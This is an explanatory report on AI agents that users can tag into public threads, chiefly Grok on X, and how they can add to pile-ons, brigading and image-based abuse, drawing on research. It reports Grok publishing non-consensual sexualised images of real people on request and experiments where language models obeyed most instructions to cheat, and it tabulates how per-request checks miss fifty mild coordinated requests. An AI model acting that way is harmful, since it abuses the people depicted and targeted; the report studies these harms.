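# Publicly Summonable AI Agents and Targeted Harassment

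## What is a publicly summonable AI agent?

A publicly summonable AI agent is an AI system that any user of a social platform can call into a public conversation, usually by tagging its account, to reply or act there. The main example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that runs on X, formerly Twitter. A user types "@grok" and a question in a post, and the @grok account replies in the same thread. Most of these exchanges are mundane. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) used a language model to sort 169,137 of them from the spring of 2025 and found that more than half were requests for information or fact-checks.

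The same mechanism works when the request is about someone outside the conversation. A user can ask the agent for a joke mocking a stranger, or for its opinion of the stranger's honesty, and the agent posts its reply where the stranger's friends and employer can read it. Users can also target people with images. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers in January 2026 after users had made non-consensual sexualised images of real women and children.

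### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a user of X posts a photo of a woman finishing a marathon and claims in the caption that she broke the course record. Another user doubts it and replies, "@grok is this true?" This was the most common message to Grok in the six months after the feature arrived, according to research by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand that the publication Indicator described.

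On X, a mention is a post that contains another account's username preceded by the @ sign, and a mention of @grok also serves as a request to the agent. Bobek and colleagues found that 79.8% of requests were replies in an existing thread, and the rest opened a new one. Users therefore usually summon the agent into a thread that already contains someone else's post.

Mei, Wolfe and colleagues found in *Grok in the Wild* that Grok responded to about 62% of requests on X between August and November 2025. A large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next) writes each reply from the request and the conversation around it. According to X's help pages, Grok can also search public posts and the web, and the system determines whether a question needs a search. The operator also gives the model standing instructions, known as prompts. xAI, which now appears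 on the code-sharing site GitHub as SpaceXAI, publishes the prompts for the @grok account there.

The answer then appears as an ordinary post beneath the second user's. Mei and colleagues name the posts in such a chain: the root, which began the conversation; the focal post, which the user is replying to; the prompt; and Grok's reply. In the marathon thread, the root and the focal post are the same. In a long argument, they may be many posts apart, and the root's author may have stopped reading hours earlier.

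Anyone who opens the thread can see the answer. X also shows replies in the home timelines of people who follow both accounts in the exchange, and of others it expects will find them relevant. But half of the Grok replies that Mei and colleagues tracked had 20 or fewer views after two days.

Under the rules in X's *About replies and mentions*, X notifies the person who posted the photo when the second user replies, and notifies the second user when Grok replies. X does not state whether Grok's reply also includes the first poster's username, which would trigger another notification. Anyone else is notified only if somebody types their username, and according to X's *About different types of posts*, a mention after the first 280 characters of a long post sends no notification.

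The exchange is about the runner, but X will not notify her of it unless somebody tags her, and she may not have an account.

### The four parties

In this story, the second user is the summoner and Grok is the agent. The operator is the company that runs Grok and sets its rules. The runner is the target, the named or pictured third party whom the output is about and who did not call the agent. The first poster can also be a target if the answer is about them. Everyone else who reads the thread is the audience. The platform is the service on which the agent posts, and it may or may not belong to the operator.

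The summoner has the most control over any one exchange, choosing its timing, subject and wording, and can apparently remove the agent's reply afterward. Mei and colleagues could retrieve only 85% of Grok's replies 48 hours after collecting them. When they checked deleted replies by hand, they found that in most cases the summoner's post was gone too, which suggests that deleting the request usually deletes the reply.

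The operator decides what the agent will refuse, how it sounds, and who may call it. For Grok on X, who may call it has changed several times. Tagging began on 7 March 2025. KOCPC's *Grok launches new feature Ask Grok* (2025) reported that Musk announced it that day, and heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* includes a test from the same afternoon. Mei and colleagues date the opening to all users to early August 2025, with tighter, undisclosed limits for people who did not pay. Both dates could be right if access widened in stages. Either way, Bobek and colleagues' sample contains public replies from March onwards.

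Around 12 March 2026, X limited the feature to subscribers, a change that Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026) described as quiet. Futurism reported that free users who tagged Grok began to get a message saying only Premium and Premium+ subscribers could use it. Gogoi's *X Restricts Access To ‘Ask Grok’ to Premium Users* gave the prices as $8 and $40 a month and noted that free users kept limited access to Grok in its own tab, away from the threads. "Any user" in the definition above therefore came to mean any user willing to pay $8 a month. That still includes a very large number of strangers, and the people they ask about gained no new power from the change.

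The audience had no part in the request either, but its members can scroll past the answer, which is not about them. If they like it, they can repeat it, quote it, or summon the agent again with a sharper question.

The target has no say before the answer appears, and X offers only limited tools afterwards. Whoever wrote the original post can hide replies to it, though any reader can still open them. A person whose username appears in a thread can leave the conversation, which stops further mentions and notifications there and currently cannot be undone. The quality filter described in X's *About the Notifications timeline* removes duplicate and apparently automated posts from the recipient's notifications. These tools mostly change what the target sees, and the answer stays available to everyone else. Making an account private goes a little further, because X keeps protected posts out of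 Grok's answers, but it does nothing about a photograph that somebody else has posted. The runner has no account and so cannot use any of these tools.

### What the term leaves out

A private chatbot can run on the same model as a publicly summonable agent. X offers both. A user can tag the agent, which then publishes its reply, or click a button at the top right of a post to open an explanation in a chat window on their own screen. If the user asks in that window for something cruel about a colleague, the response stays on their screen unless they copy it and publish it themselves.

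An audience also changes what users ask for. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, collected 182,707 public threads involving Grok and compared them with older chatbot logs, nearly all of which record a single person talking to a chatbot. They argue that people on a social platform are managing how they look to others, and so have reasons to argue for show that they lack in private. Users in these threads often asked Grok to referee political disputes. This fits the marathon example, where the question to Grok is also a remark to the person who posted the photo.

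Reply bots that nobody called are a separate nuisance. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) complained in February about AI accounts that answer people's posts with bland commentary, using software known as "reply guy" tools. Since X acted against them on 23 February, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported, outside developers using X's programming interface can post an automated reply only if the original author has mentioned their account or quoted their post. According to OpenTweet's *Fix* (2026), a vendor's guide for developers whose bots had stopped replying, X calls such a bot "summoned" and exempts customers on its enterprise tier from the rule.

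The rule comes close to separating uninvited bots from summonable ones. X also tells developers to get users' explicit consent before sending them automated replies, and to respect requests to opt out. Both rules protect the person who receives the reply. In the marathon thread, that is the second user, who asked for it. Neither rule requires permission from the person the reply discusses, so a bot could comply with both and still post something vile about the runner.

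Finally, personal agents do jobs for one owner. One example is Grok Bot, which xAI released in 2026 and which, despite its name, is separate from the @grok account. *X offers free API credits for its Grok Bot* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a paid assistant that can search posts, read its owner's timeline, check mentions and compile reports. xAI presents it as a small team of bots that pass work among themselves and consult the owner on judgment calls. Its reports go to the owner, and a stranger cannot tag it into a thread. An owner could use such a tool to gather material on somebody, but would still have to make that material public themselves.

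### Other agents that people can summon

X users can summon AskPerplexity, an account run by the AI search company Perplexity, as well as Grok. Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted requests to both in 2025. Perplexity does not own X, so two separate companies have some control over an AskPerplexity reply that harms somebody, whereas Grok's operator and X are parts of the same business.

Meta AI mostly falls outside the definition. Meta has built it into Instagram and WhatsApp, but Bobek and colleagues cite the Instagram version as typical of deployments in which the exchange stays between the user and the assistant. They treat X as structurally different.

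Older and much simpler bots respond to the same kind of trigger. On Reddit, a site made up of topic forums, RemindMeBot answers a comment containing its command and later sends the user a reminder. Members of a Discord server, a group chat space that is often invitation-only, can call bots with typed commands, and anyone who can read that channel can see the reply. Developers on Bluesky, a rival to X, run accounts that answer mentions. Most of these bots do one fixed thing, so a summoner can do little to a third person with them. Connecting a language model to the same trigger removes that limit, because the model will attempt almost any request that its rules allow. The replies also vary in how public they are. A channel with forty members has a smaller audience than X, but harassment there may well be worse for the target if those members are classmates.

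### Words for the harm

In everyday use, harassment is hostile conduct aimed at a particular person that would frighten, humiliate or wear down a reasonable person in the same position, either because it is repeated or because a single act is severe. Legal definitions vary by country. A user who spends a month insulting a local councillor under everything she writes is harassing her, but one rude reply normally isn't harassment.

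Researchers who label posts in bulk use "harassment" more loosely. Bobek and colleagues assigned each request to Grok a single purpose, with harassment as one option. Their examples of harassment include a request to make a pictured person look unflattering and a request that insulted another user in passing. A single insulting request can therefore be labeled harassment, but the label doesn't show whether the same user has made that request every day for a month or whether fifty other people made it that afternoon.

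In a pile-on, many people direct hostile messages at one target in a short time, whether or not they coordinate. For example, a teacher posts a clumsy joke, an account with a large following quotes it to mock it, and by evening two thousand strangers have written to the teacher. Each may have sent only one message, and most would be surprised to hear it called harassment.

In brigading, members of one community go together into another space to attack or disrupt it. For example, regulars on one football club's forum might agree to flood a rival club's forum with abuse until its moderators have to close it for the night. A pile-on can grow out of a brigade, but often does not.

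Doxxing is publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, without consent. If a player angry about a bad review posts the reviewer's street and the name of her children's school, that is doxxing, even if a determined person could have found both elsewhere. X advises Grok's users not to share their own or anyone else's personal data with it. That advice covers the information users give Grok, not a summoner's request for a stranger's address.

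## How do pile-ons and brigading work without AI?

Pile-ons and brigades were common long before anyone could tag a chatbot into a thread. The most detailed research on how they work covers 2014 to 2021, when X was still Twitter. Its figures are out of date, but most of the features that attackers used then still exist.

### How an accusation draws a crowd

Many pile-ons start when someone accuses a person of breaking a moral rule that the accuser's community cares about. An account with a large following repeats the accusation, and its followers, many of whom had never heard of the target before, write to the target individually. Each message punishes the supposed offence and shows the sender's community that the sender shares its values. In 2021 the communication scholar Alice Marwick called this pattern morally motivated networked harassment, "networked" because social media connects the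 participants.

Marwick built this account from interviews with 28 targets of online harassment, most of them in North America, and nine people who worked on safety at platforms. One target was a musician who had posted a thread criticising a restaurant for advertising its Chinese food as cleaner than the usual kind. Over several days, hundreds of people attacked the musician, mostly for supposed racism against white people. Large accounts that sided with the musician had also shared the thread, and the musician worried that their followers would start a second pile-on against the restaurant's owner.

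The account that spreads the accusation matters a great deal. Another interviewee's tweet about young adult novels drew little notice until somebody with about 50,000 followers called it racist. Someone with that many followers can set off a pile-on without sending abuse or asking anyone else to, which makes it hard to say who is responsible.

Sometimes people dislike a target before they have anything to accuse them of. When a writer who campaigns against the stigma of being fat asked readers for money to write full time, members of a hostile forum decided that this was a kind of fraud and tried to work out the writer's hours and spending to prove it. The writer then received hundreds of messages a day. They were full of sexist insults and abuse about the writer's weight, but their main theme was that the money was undeserved.

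Marwick also advertised for people who had harassed others, but none came forward, so the account of harassers' motives relies on how targets and platform staff interpreted them. The account fits some attacks better than others, because much harassment isn't prompted by an accusation.

### Raids from one community on another

Brigades are easier to trace than other pile-ons because somebody usually posts a link. In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) found 137,113 cases on Reddit between January 2014 and April 2017 in which a post in one community linked to a post in another. They compared each linked thread with an unlinked thread created at about the same time in the same community. In the 12 hours after a link appeared, comments from the linking community's members rose 8.8-fold in the linked threads and 1.6-fold in the comparison threads.

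The researchers counted a link as a mobilisation if it exceeded that 1.6-fold baseline, and 22,075 did. A program trained on human judgements identified 1,809 of these that had begun with a hostile post, or about one in 76 of all links. Fewer than 1% of communities started 74% of these attacks, and fewer than 0.1% started 38%. The attacks mostly targeted communities that discussed similar subjects from a different point of view.

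On Reddit, a few very active members of a community usually posted the hostile links, and more casual members did most of the attacking. Only 17% of the attackers' earlier comments were in their home community, compared with 30% for similar members who stayed out of the fight. Kumar and colleagues connect this to psychological research in which people on the edge of a group attack outsiders to raise their standing inside it.

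Moderators removed 20.5% of comments in the attacked threads and 0.8% in the comparison threads. The attackers replied mainly to each other, and their replies to defenders were concentrated on a few people. Kumar and colleagues scored each user by the likelihood that a chain of replies starting from an attacker would reach them. The score was zero for 83% of defenders and at least ten times the average for about 1%. Over the next month, defenders commented less in their own community and attackers commented more there.

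Defenders stayed more active where they had answered the attackers directly and angrily. Kumar and colleagues suggest that fighting back may work better than ignoring a raid. The comparison doesn't establish this, because communities with more committed members may be more likely both to fight back and to stay active. The measures are also rough. The program that judged hostility was right about 80% of the time in testing, and "attacker" covers any member of the linking community who commented, however politely. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018), which identified conflicts from how users behaved in their home communities and in others, found that 77.2% of them ran in both directions. Large communities took part in more conflicts, but most of those were minor.

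Raids can also cross from one site to another. In *You Know What to Do*, Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues (2018) studied attacks on YouTube videos that began on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. A user posts a link to a video on the board, sometimes with a hint. Hateful comments soon appear under the video, and some of the commenters return to the board to boast. The researchers identified raids by the rate of hateful comments and how closely their timing matched activity on the board. A raid differs from the opposition that controversial videos usually attract because it brings a sudden crowd of people who had no previous interest in the video.

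Mariconti and colleagues then tried to use a video's title, description, speech and thumbnail to predict whether it would be raided. They had 428 raided videos from the summer of 2016, 789 that 4chan users had linked but not raided, and 14,444 others from YouTube. Words such as "police", "black" and "gun" were typical of the speech in raided videos. Their best model rated a raided video as more at risk than one that wasn't raided 94% of the time. But raids were so rare that only about 3% of the videos it flagged had been raided. When they limited the test to videos already linked on 4chan, the figure was about 35%. A video's subject can make a raid more likely, but much also seems to depend on who happens to see the link.

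*TUBERAIDER* (2023) concerns tracing a raid on a YouTube video back to the community it came from. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) studied communities around otome games (romantic story games aimed at women) and looked for signs of coordination in the posts. It flagged 191 clusters marked by near-identical wording, close timing, accounts with little history and a single target.

### Raids by bots

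A raid carried out by people needs enough of them to take part. In 2021, attackers on the livestreaming site Twitch avoided this limit by using bots to flood the chat beside a live video with hateful messages. For *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), Han, Seering and colleagues collected about 245 million chat messages from 9,664 popular channels over two weeks in September 2021. They searched for near-copies of messages from suspect accounts that Twitch users had listed, and found 60 raids on 57 channels.

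Half of the raided channels faced at least 32 bots, and one faced 222. Most raids lasted less than 16 seconds. About four in five bots sent only one message, and a quarter of them were no more than two days old when they first posted. New accounts were easy to open because they required only an email address.

Nearly all of the raids contained anti-Black racism, but only 10.5% of the streamers raided were Black. Han and colleagues call this "canned hate", the same text pasted into channel after channel regardless of who was streaming. A summonable agent can write something new about each target, which the bots of 2021 could not do.

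Han and colleagues also interviewed seven streamers who were Black, LGBTQ+ or both, and their experience was much worse than the chat data suggest. One described a raid that lasted three and a half hours of a four-and-a-half-hour broadcast. Four of the seven saw the raids as part of a wider campaign that also used other sites. Attackers published one streamer's address and phone number, made videos to spread them, and flooded the phone with calls. Part of the gap comes from sampling, because the chat data left out channels averaging fewer than 100 viewers, to protect the privacy of small groups, and the interviewees were people whom attackers had conspicuously singled out. There were probably two kinds of attack that summer, one indiscriminate and brief and the other personal and persistent.

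### The features that carry an attack

All these attacks relied on features that people use every day for harmless purposes. Researchers use the term "affordances" for the actions that a platform's design makes possible or easy.

A reply reaches the target and also appears beneath the target's post, where newcomers can see it and join in. Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues (2022) studied a random sample of more than 85,300 Twitter conversations in *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets*. Toxic tweets often came at the start of a conversation, and a toxic first reply to a toxic tweet was associated with a more toxic conversation overall. Among toxic conversations, those with more participants were more toxic. Abuse may attract more participants, or larger groups may simply include more abusive people.

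Quoting a post shows it to a new audience. Twitter introduced quoting in April 2015, according to *Quote RTs on Twitter* (2016). A user can republish someone's post with a comment attached, so the user's followers see the target and the accusation together, and any of them can quote it again. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) includes some evidence that quoting and hostility go together. Among Twitter users who were also on a rival site, Gettr, tweets that mentioned heavily quoted accounts were more toxic than those that mentioned seldom quoted accounts. On Bluesky, a person can detach their post from someone else's quote of it, which *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) describes as a way to reduce the risk of dog-piling (pile-ons). Bluesky users can also restrict who may reply.

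Tagging puts a message in the target's notifications even when it is part of a conversation they would never have seen. It can also bring in a third party, such as an ally with a large following or the target's employer. In the Gettr study, tweets that mentioned any account were more toxic than tweets that mentioned none.

Search helps attackers find people to attack. One of Marwick's interviewees criticised a screenwriter on Twitter without tagging him. The screenwriter found the post by searching for his own name and shared it, with an insult, with about a million followers. On Twitch, attackers could search by label. In May 2021 the site added more than 350 labels, many describing identity, so that viewers could find streamers like themselves. Han and colleagues found an LGBTQ+ label on 13.5% of raided channels, compared with 2.4% of the rest, and a Black or African American label on 9.6%,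 compared with 0.2%. The sample had only 57 raided channels, so each of their percentages represents a handful of streamers, but the gaps are wide. Some streamers had already advised others not to use the labels.

A screenshot gives attackers a copy that the author can't delete, detach or hide. Attackers can share it on a site where the author has no account, or collect screenshots for years and publish them as a dossier, known in online slang as "receipts". Nobody knows how many attacks spread this way. The Reddit and 4chan studies both started from links, so they would have missed a raid that began with a screenshot.

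Attackers usually combine several of these features. For example, a forum user searches for a name, takes a screenshot of an old post and shares it. A larger account then posts the screenshot with a comment, and its followers seek out the author to send replies. Blocking the larger account doesn't stop those followers from replying.

### Why harmless messages can add up to harm

Rules against harassment often assume that one person keeps bothering another, which doesn't fit a pile-on. One of Marwick's interviewees explained that Twitter's staff might act if one person sent fifty insulting messages, but in a pile-on one person posts a single insulting quote and fifty followers each send one message. A moderator who opens any one of the fifty sees a rude remark, which may break no rule. Marwick argues that moderators who judge posts one at a time can miss the pile-on.

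The target receives all of the messages. The teacher whose clumsy joke drew two thousand messages in an evening would need almost three hours to read them at five seconds each, and messages from friends would be mixed in with the rest. The teacher also can't tell which of the strangers, if any, means to do something worse. Another interviewee, whose picture someone had shared on a school gossip site, said that not knowing who was responsible meant it could be anybody walking past in the street.

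Each sender sees much less of this, only their own remark and perhaps the few above it. Stopping one sender would make almost no difference to the target, so none of them has much reason to feel responsible.

Regulators have begun to treat the volume of posts as a problem in itself. According to *A safer life online for women and girls*, a consultation document from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, pile-ons can amount to harassment, and misogynistic speech, though often legal, can do harm at scale. Ofcom's final guidance, announced in *Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms* (2025), asks companies to consider limiting how much users can post, letting users block many accounts at once and making it easier to report many posts together. These measures go beyond what UK law requires.

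Counting messages isn't always enough to tell an attack from widespread criticism. A minister who announces an unpopular tax will get thousands of angry replies, and most people would not want a platform to suppress them. Several of Marwick's interviewees, all targets of harassment themselves, thought harassing neo-Nazis or racists was justified. Any rule based on message volume therefore needs some other sign that an attack is under way.

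The otome study proposes a few such signs for moderators to check: similar wording within a six-hour window, a surge of accounts less than 30 days old, and a fast rise in the share of toxic posts. These would probably have caught the Twitch bots. They would work less well against a crowd of long-standing users who are sincerely outraged and write their own insults. The study notes that varied wording and slow posting require other methods.

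### What it does to targets

Most people who post in public do not face this all the time. Peña-Fernández, Peña-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Shooting the Messenger?*, examined 60,684 replies on X to 200 Spanish journalists and news outlets around the July 2023 general election. They describe harassment and hate speech as a minor but systemic problem, particularly in its political and gender aspects. Surveys of the general public mostly measure what people see. Ofcom's *Experiences of hateful content* (2026) found that 77% of adult internet users in the UK had come across hateful content in the past year, but this figure does not show how many had been targeted.

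The best recent evidence on targets concerns women in public life. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UN's gender equality agency, presents a survey of 641 women in 119 countries, mainly journalists, activists, human rights defenders and writers, conducted between August and November 2025. To avoid online abuse, 41% censored themselves on social media and 19% did so at work. Among writers and other public communicators, half censored themselves on social media. Almost a quarter of the women said they had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression linked to online violence, and 13% reported post-traumatic stress disorder.

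The share of women journalists who self-censor on social media had risen from 30% in a similar 2020 survey to 45%. The increase was statistically significant, but the researchers recruited both groups through professional networks, and women with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Posetti and colleagues say the results can't be generalised to all women in these jobs. Their definition of online violence also covers threats, surveillance and sexual images, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of pile-ons.

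*Letter to Parliament regarding women and girls online safety* summarises Ofcom's research on women in British politics, which similarly found that abuse left them isolated and doubting their abilities. Marwick's musician reported being seriously depressed for a week and still avoiding the subjects of racism, sexism and politics long afterwards, which is roughly what the attackers would have wanted.

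Not every target withdraws. In *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies*, Aleksandric, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2022) sampled 79,800 conversations and tracked the users who started them for nine weeks. Some targets of toxic replies avoided further contact, while others took revenge, took countermeasures or tried to negotiate. Targets were more likely than other users who started conversations to keep talking, to reply in a toxic way themselves and to unfollow the person who started the toxicity. A single nasty reply is easier to answer than a raid, which may explain why these users stayed while Reddit's defenders posted less.

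Abuse can also continue offline. According to UN Türkiye's *Seven in ten women human rights defenders, activists and journalists* (2025), four in ten women in the same UN survey reported offline attacks connected to digital abuse. Of the quarter who had gone to the police about online violence, only 10% said that charges had followed, and another 24% said that officers had made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media or avoiding controversial subjects.

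## What does a summonable agent add to an attack?

A summonable agent writes text or edits pictures on request and publishes the result immediately, which could make harassment worse in several ways. Researchers have measured some of these effects. Others are inferred from how the agent works or from experiments in other settings, and a few are conjecture.

### One public reply instead of four steps

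Summonable agents most clearly change attacks that use images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps that a person used to go through to make and spread a non-consensual sexualised image. They found a tool, typically a dedicated app, a website or a specially trained model, then obtained and uploaded a picture of the target, generated the new image in private, and posted it publicly. On X, one request can do all of this, because the tool is part of the platform, the picture is often already in the thread, and Grok's reply publishes the image.

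The person had a chance to stop at each of the old steps. The tool might cost money or look untrustworthy, and the finished image stayed on their own device until they chose to share it. Someone who made one in anger could decide the next morning not to share it. On X, the image is public as soon as the summoner can see it, so there is no private draft to reconsider. By the time the summoner deletes it, other people may have saved it.

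The merged process works in practice. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 conversations from February and March 2026 in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok posted one. Any claim that merging the steps increased the total amount of such abuse is an inference, because their data begin after X restricted Grok's image tools in January and they had no comparable earlier sample. Some of these users might otherwise have gone to a nudifying website.

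Writing an insult never took four steps, so a summonable agent has fewer steps to combine. It does save the summoner from researching the target, because Grok can search public posts and use what it finds in its reply.

### Less money, time and skill

Grok's median reply time in spring 2025 was 2.68 minutes, according to Bobek and colleagues. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) analysed 47,899 verification requests from January and February 2026 and say the answers typically arrived within seconds. X later required a subscription to tag Grok, which restored some of the cost of summoning it. By October 2026, however, Wack and Warren described the restriction as applying only at times of high demand, so free users can apparently still tag Grok at other times.

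Making a convincing fake picture once took software and practice, but a summoner can now get one from an agent with a one-sentence request. Anybody could already write an insult, so for text the agent mostly improves the quality. It can write something fluent and specific to the target, perhaps in a language the summoner barely speaks.

Making attacks easier should draw in people who would not have bothered before, but the evidence for this is mixed. Fontana and colleagues traced their confirmed cases to 839 users, and 669 of these appeared only once, which fits the idea that an easy tool attracts casual abusers. The other 170, however, accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3%. Some of the 669 probably made other requests too, because the researchers sampled Grok's replies rather than collecting them all. The reduction in effort is well documented, but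 the effect on the number of attackers is an inference, and an easy tool clearly also suits a small group of persistent attackers.

### A reply beneath the target's own post

An agent's reply can appear in the target's own thread. Wack and Warren sampled replies that asked Grok to verify posts. Of the posts still online, 84.5% were top-level posts rather than replies, so the request and Grok's answer usually appeared under somebody's original post. The sample covers only requests containing one of four stock phrases, such as a request to fact-check something, so jokes and image edits may follow a different pattern.

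*'Grok, is this true?'* (Paisana, Couraceiro and colleagues, 2026) examined 525 replies that called on Grok under posts by Portuguese parties and their leaders in the ten weeks before the May 2025 election. Only 1% of these replies had a clearly positive tone.

Politicians expect hostile replies and usually have supporters who answer them. A private person's post may have no other comments, so the agent's reply could be the first thing a visitor reads after the post. Researchers have measured where the agent's replies appear, but the claim that they do more harm beneath the target's own post is inferred from research on pile-ons, where replies beneath a post help newcomers join in. The claim also applies only when the target has posted something, and the marathon runner had no thread of her own.

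### The voice of a machine

When a user calls somebody a liar, readers can dismiss it as a stranger's opinion. But if the user asks Grok whether the person is lying and Grok says yes, the accusation seems to come from a party with no stake in the quarrel. Migliarini and colleagues argue that Grok's answers carry authority because users see it as neutral. Paisana and colleagues call one of the uses they observed "argumentation by proxy".

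Several experiments suggest that people believe such answers. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) tested fact-checks by language models on 1,592 people in the United States. The fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones had in other studies. Participants' reactions split along party lines when they were told that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they were told it came from Perplexity. According to *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent* (2026), language models' fact-checks changed people's trust in news even when the fact-checks were wrong or inconclusive. If the same is true of accusations against people, a summoner may not need the agent to agree, because an evasive answer could leave readers in doubt.

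The agent's apparent neutrality may matter less than it seems. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 people in the United States discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT, which persuaded them less if they thought it was biased. But in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent*, a chatbot's perceived politics did not affect how well it reduced trust in false headlines. Readers who distrust Elon Musk may discount what Grok posts about a person, but this evidence is too inconsistent to say by how much.

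All these experiments dealt with news or policy. An accusation that a runner cheated is also a factual claim, so the results probably carry over to it. Readers would often struggle to check such a claim, because Grok usually doesn't name its sources. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred only to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict without any evidence. Whether an insult has a different effect when it comes from a chatbot is conjecture. Some targets may find it more humiliating, and others easier to laugh off.

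Using an agent may also protect the user from retaliation, which would give an attacker one less reason to hold back. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections of false claims that users wrote themselves with 50 that relied on Grok. Within 24 hours, 36 of the users who wrote their own corrections had received at least one personal attack, and none of those who used Grok had.

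That result probably looks clearer than it is. Some of the corrections that relied on Grok simply asked it to check a claim, which is less provocative than telling somebody they are wrong. The study also included only corrections that had received a reply, and Grok's own answer may have counted as one. If so, some of the 50 may have had no human reply. The result is weak evidence about corrections, and applying it to harassment requires a further inference.

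### Who feels responsible

People may ask a machine to do things that they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with small sums of money. In their first experiment, 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls and earned between one and six cents for each, depending on the number reported. They could earn more by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. Others had a simple program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

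- About 75% were honest when they had to specify which number the program should report for each roll.
- About 50% were honest when they chose example data to train the program on.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the delegation groups could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and they were roughly as honest as participants in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicit the instruction has to be, since a dial lets people profit from a lie without stating it.

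People instruct a tagged agent in ordinary language, much as they would write to a colleague, rather than by setting a dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote such instructions, some for a human and some for a language model. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask the model for significantly more cheating than the human. In the fourth study, where a tax on earnings went to the Red Cross, people told machines to declare slightly less of their income than they told humans to declare (82.9% on average, compared with 85.0%).

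Humans and language models differed much more in whether they obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95% of them in the die task and about 60% in the tax task.

Köbis and colleagues' finding on obedience is the one that applies best to harassment. A teenager who wants a degrading picture of a classmate no longer has to find someone with editing skills who is willing to make it. The exact rates of obedience may not carry over, because they tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, and did not test Grok. They also point out that bad behaviour could increase even if people are no more willing to ask a machine than a person, because asking becomes easier and more common.

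The findings on willingness apply less well to harassment. Lying about a die roll has no identifiable victim, and the participants were lying for money. A summoner's request is also public and shows their username, so it is harder to deny. But a written request can be as vague as a dial setting. A summoner can ask for the agent's honest opinion of a stranger and leave the agent to decide how unkind to be.

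The experiments recorded what people requested, not how responsible they felt. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern. The idea that summoners feel less responsible is therefore plausible but still conjecture.

Other people's judgements might also affect summoners, but the evidence on how people assign blame is mixed. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame score of 78.4 and the user 45. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) describes an opposite effect, in which people hold a human more responsible for a team's error if the teammate is an AI. Which effect applies may depend on the summoner's wording. Someone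 who asked a neutral question and got a vicious answer resembles the user in the bank story, but someone who asked for a vicious joke chose the harm.

### Requests that others can copy

Unlike requests to a private chatbot, requests to an agent on X can be imitated by other users, who can see what was asked, who it was about and whether it worked. Fontana and colleagues left raw conversations and detailed prompts out of their paper because these could help people repeat the abuse, but X users can find the same information by scrolling.

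Some phrases for summoning Grok have spread. Paisana and colleagues describe "Grok, is this true?" as a template that people share and that people outside X now recognise too. People no longer always mean it literally. Wack and Warren studied requests that all contained a stock fact-checking phrase, and the language model they used to sort them classified 24.4% as rhetorical or as not containing a question. They also spot-checked the requests and found that some users were tagging Grok to mock the person who had posted.

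This supports the idea that people copy each other's requests, but it does not show that abusive requests spread the same way. A test would need to record which requests people had seen before they made their own. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of users in their sample called Grok only once, which could reflect imitation, curiosity or the limits of the sample. The claim that people copy abusive requests is therefore an inference. Public refusals might discourage onlookers or show them which wording to avoid, but both effects are conjecture.

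### Fifty mild requests

An agent that handles each request separately can take part in a pile-on without any of its replies breaking a rule. Suppose the owner of a small café posts that she is banning laptops at lunchtime because they lose her trade. The post annoys people, and in one afternoon fifty strangers each tag an agent once beneath it. One asks whether her claim about lost trade is plausible. Others ask for a joke about the café, a rating of her manners out of ten, or a guess, based on her old posts, at what she is like to work for. The agent answers all fifty in a light tone and without swearing.

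| Check | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's rules on what to refuse | One request and the posts above it | A mild question or joke, so the agent answers |
| An automatic filter for abusive language | One finished reply | No slur, threat or obscenity |
| A cap on requests per summoner | One person's requests that day | One request, which is below any likely cap |
| A moderator handling a report | The reported post | A teasing remark that breaks no rule |

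The café owner gets fifty notifications from strangers, and up to fifty more if the agent's replies include her username. Her post now has a hundred posts beneath it, many about her manners and her temper, and customers who look up the café may read them. The agent's replies are all different and some draw on things she wrote, so she can't dismiss them as spam. She closes her account that night, though none of the fifty people who summoned the agent did much.

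The checks in the table are typical, and xAI may have others. The fifty requests are parallel replies in the thread, so an agent that reads only the posts above each request would miss the other forty-nine. If the strangers had quoted the café owner's post to their own followers, each request would have been in a separate thread.

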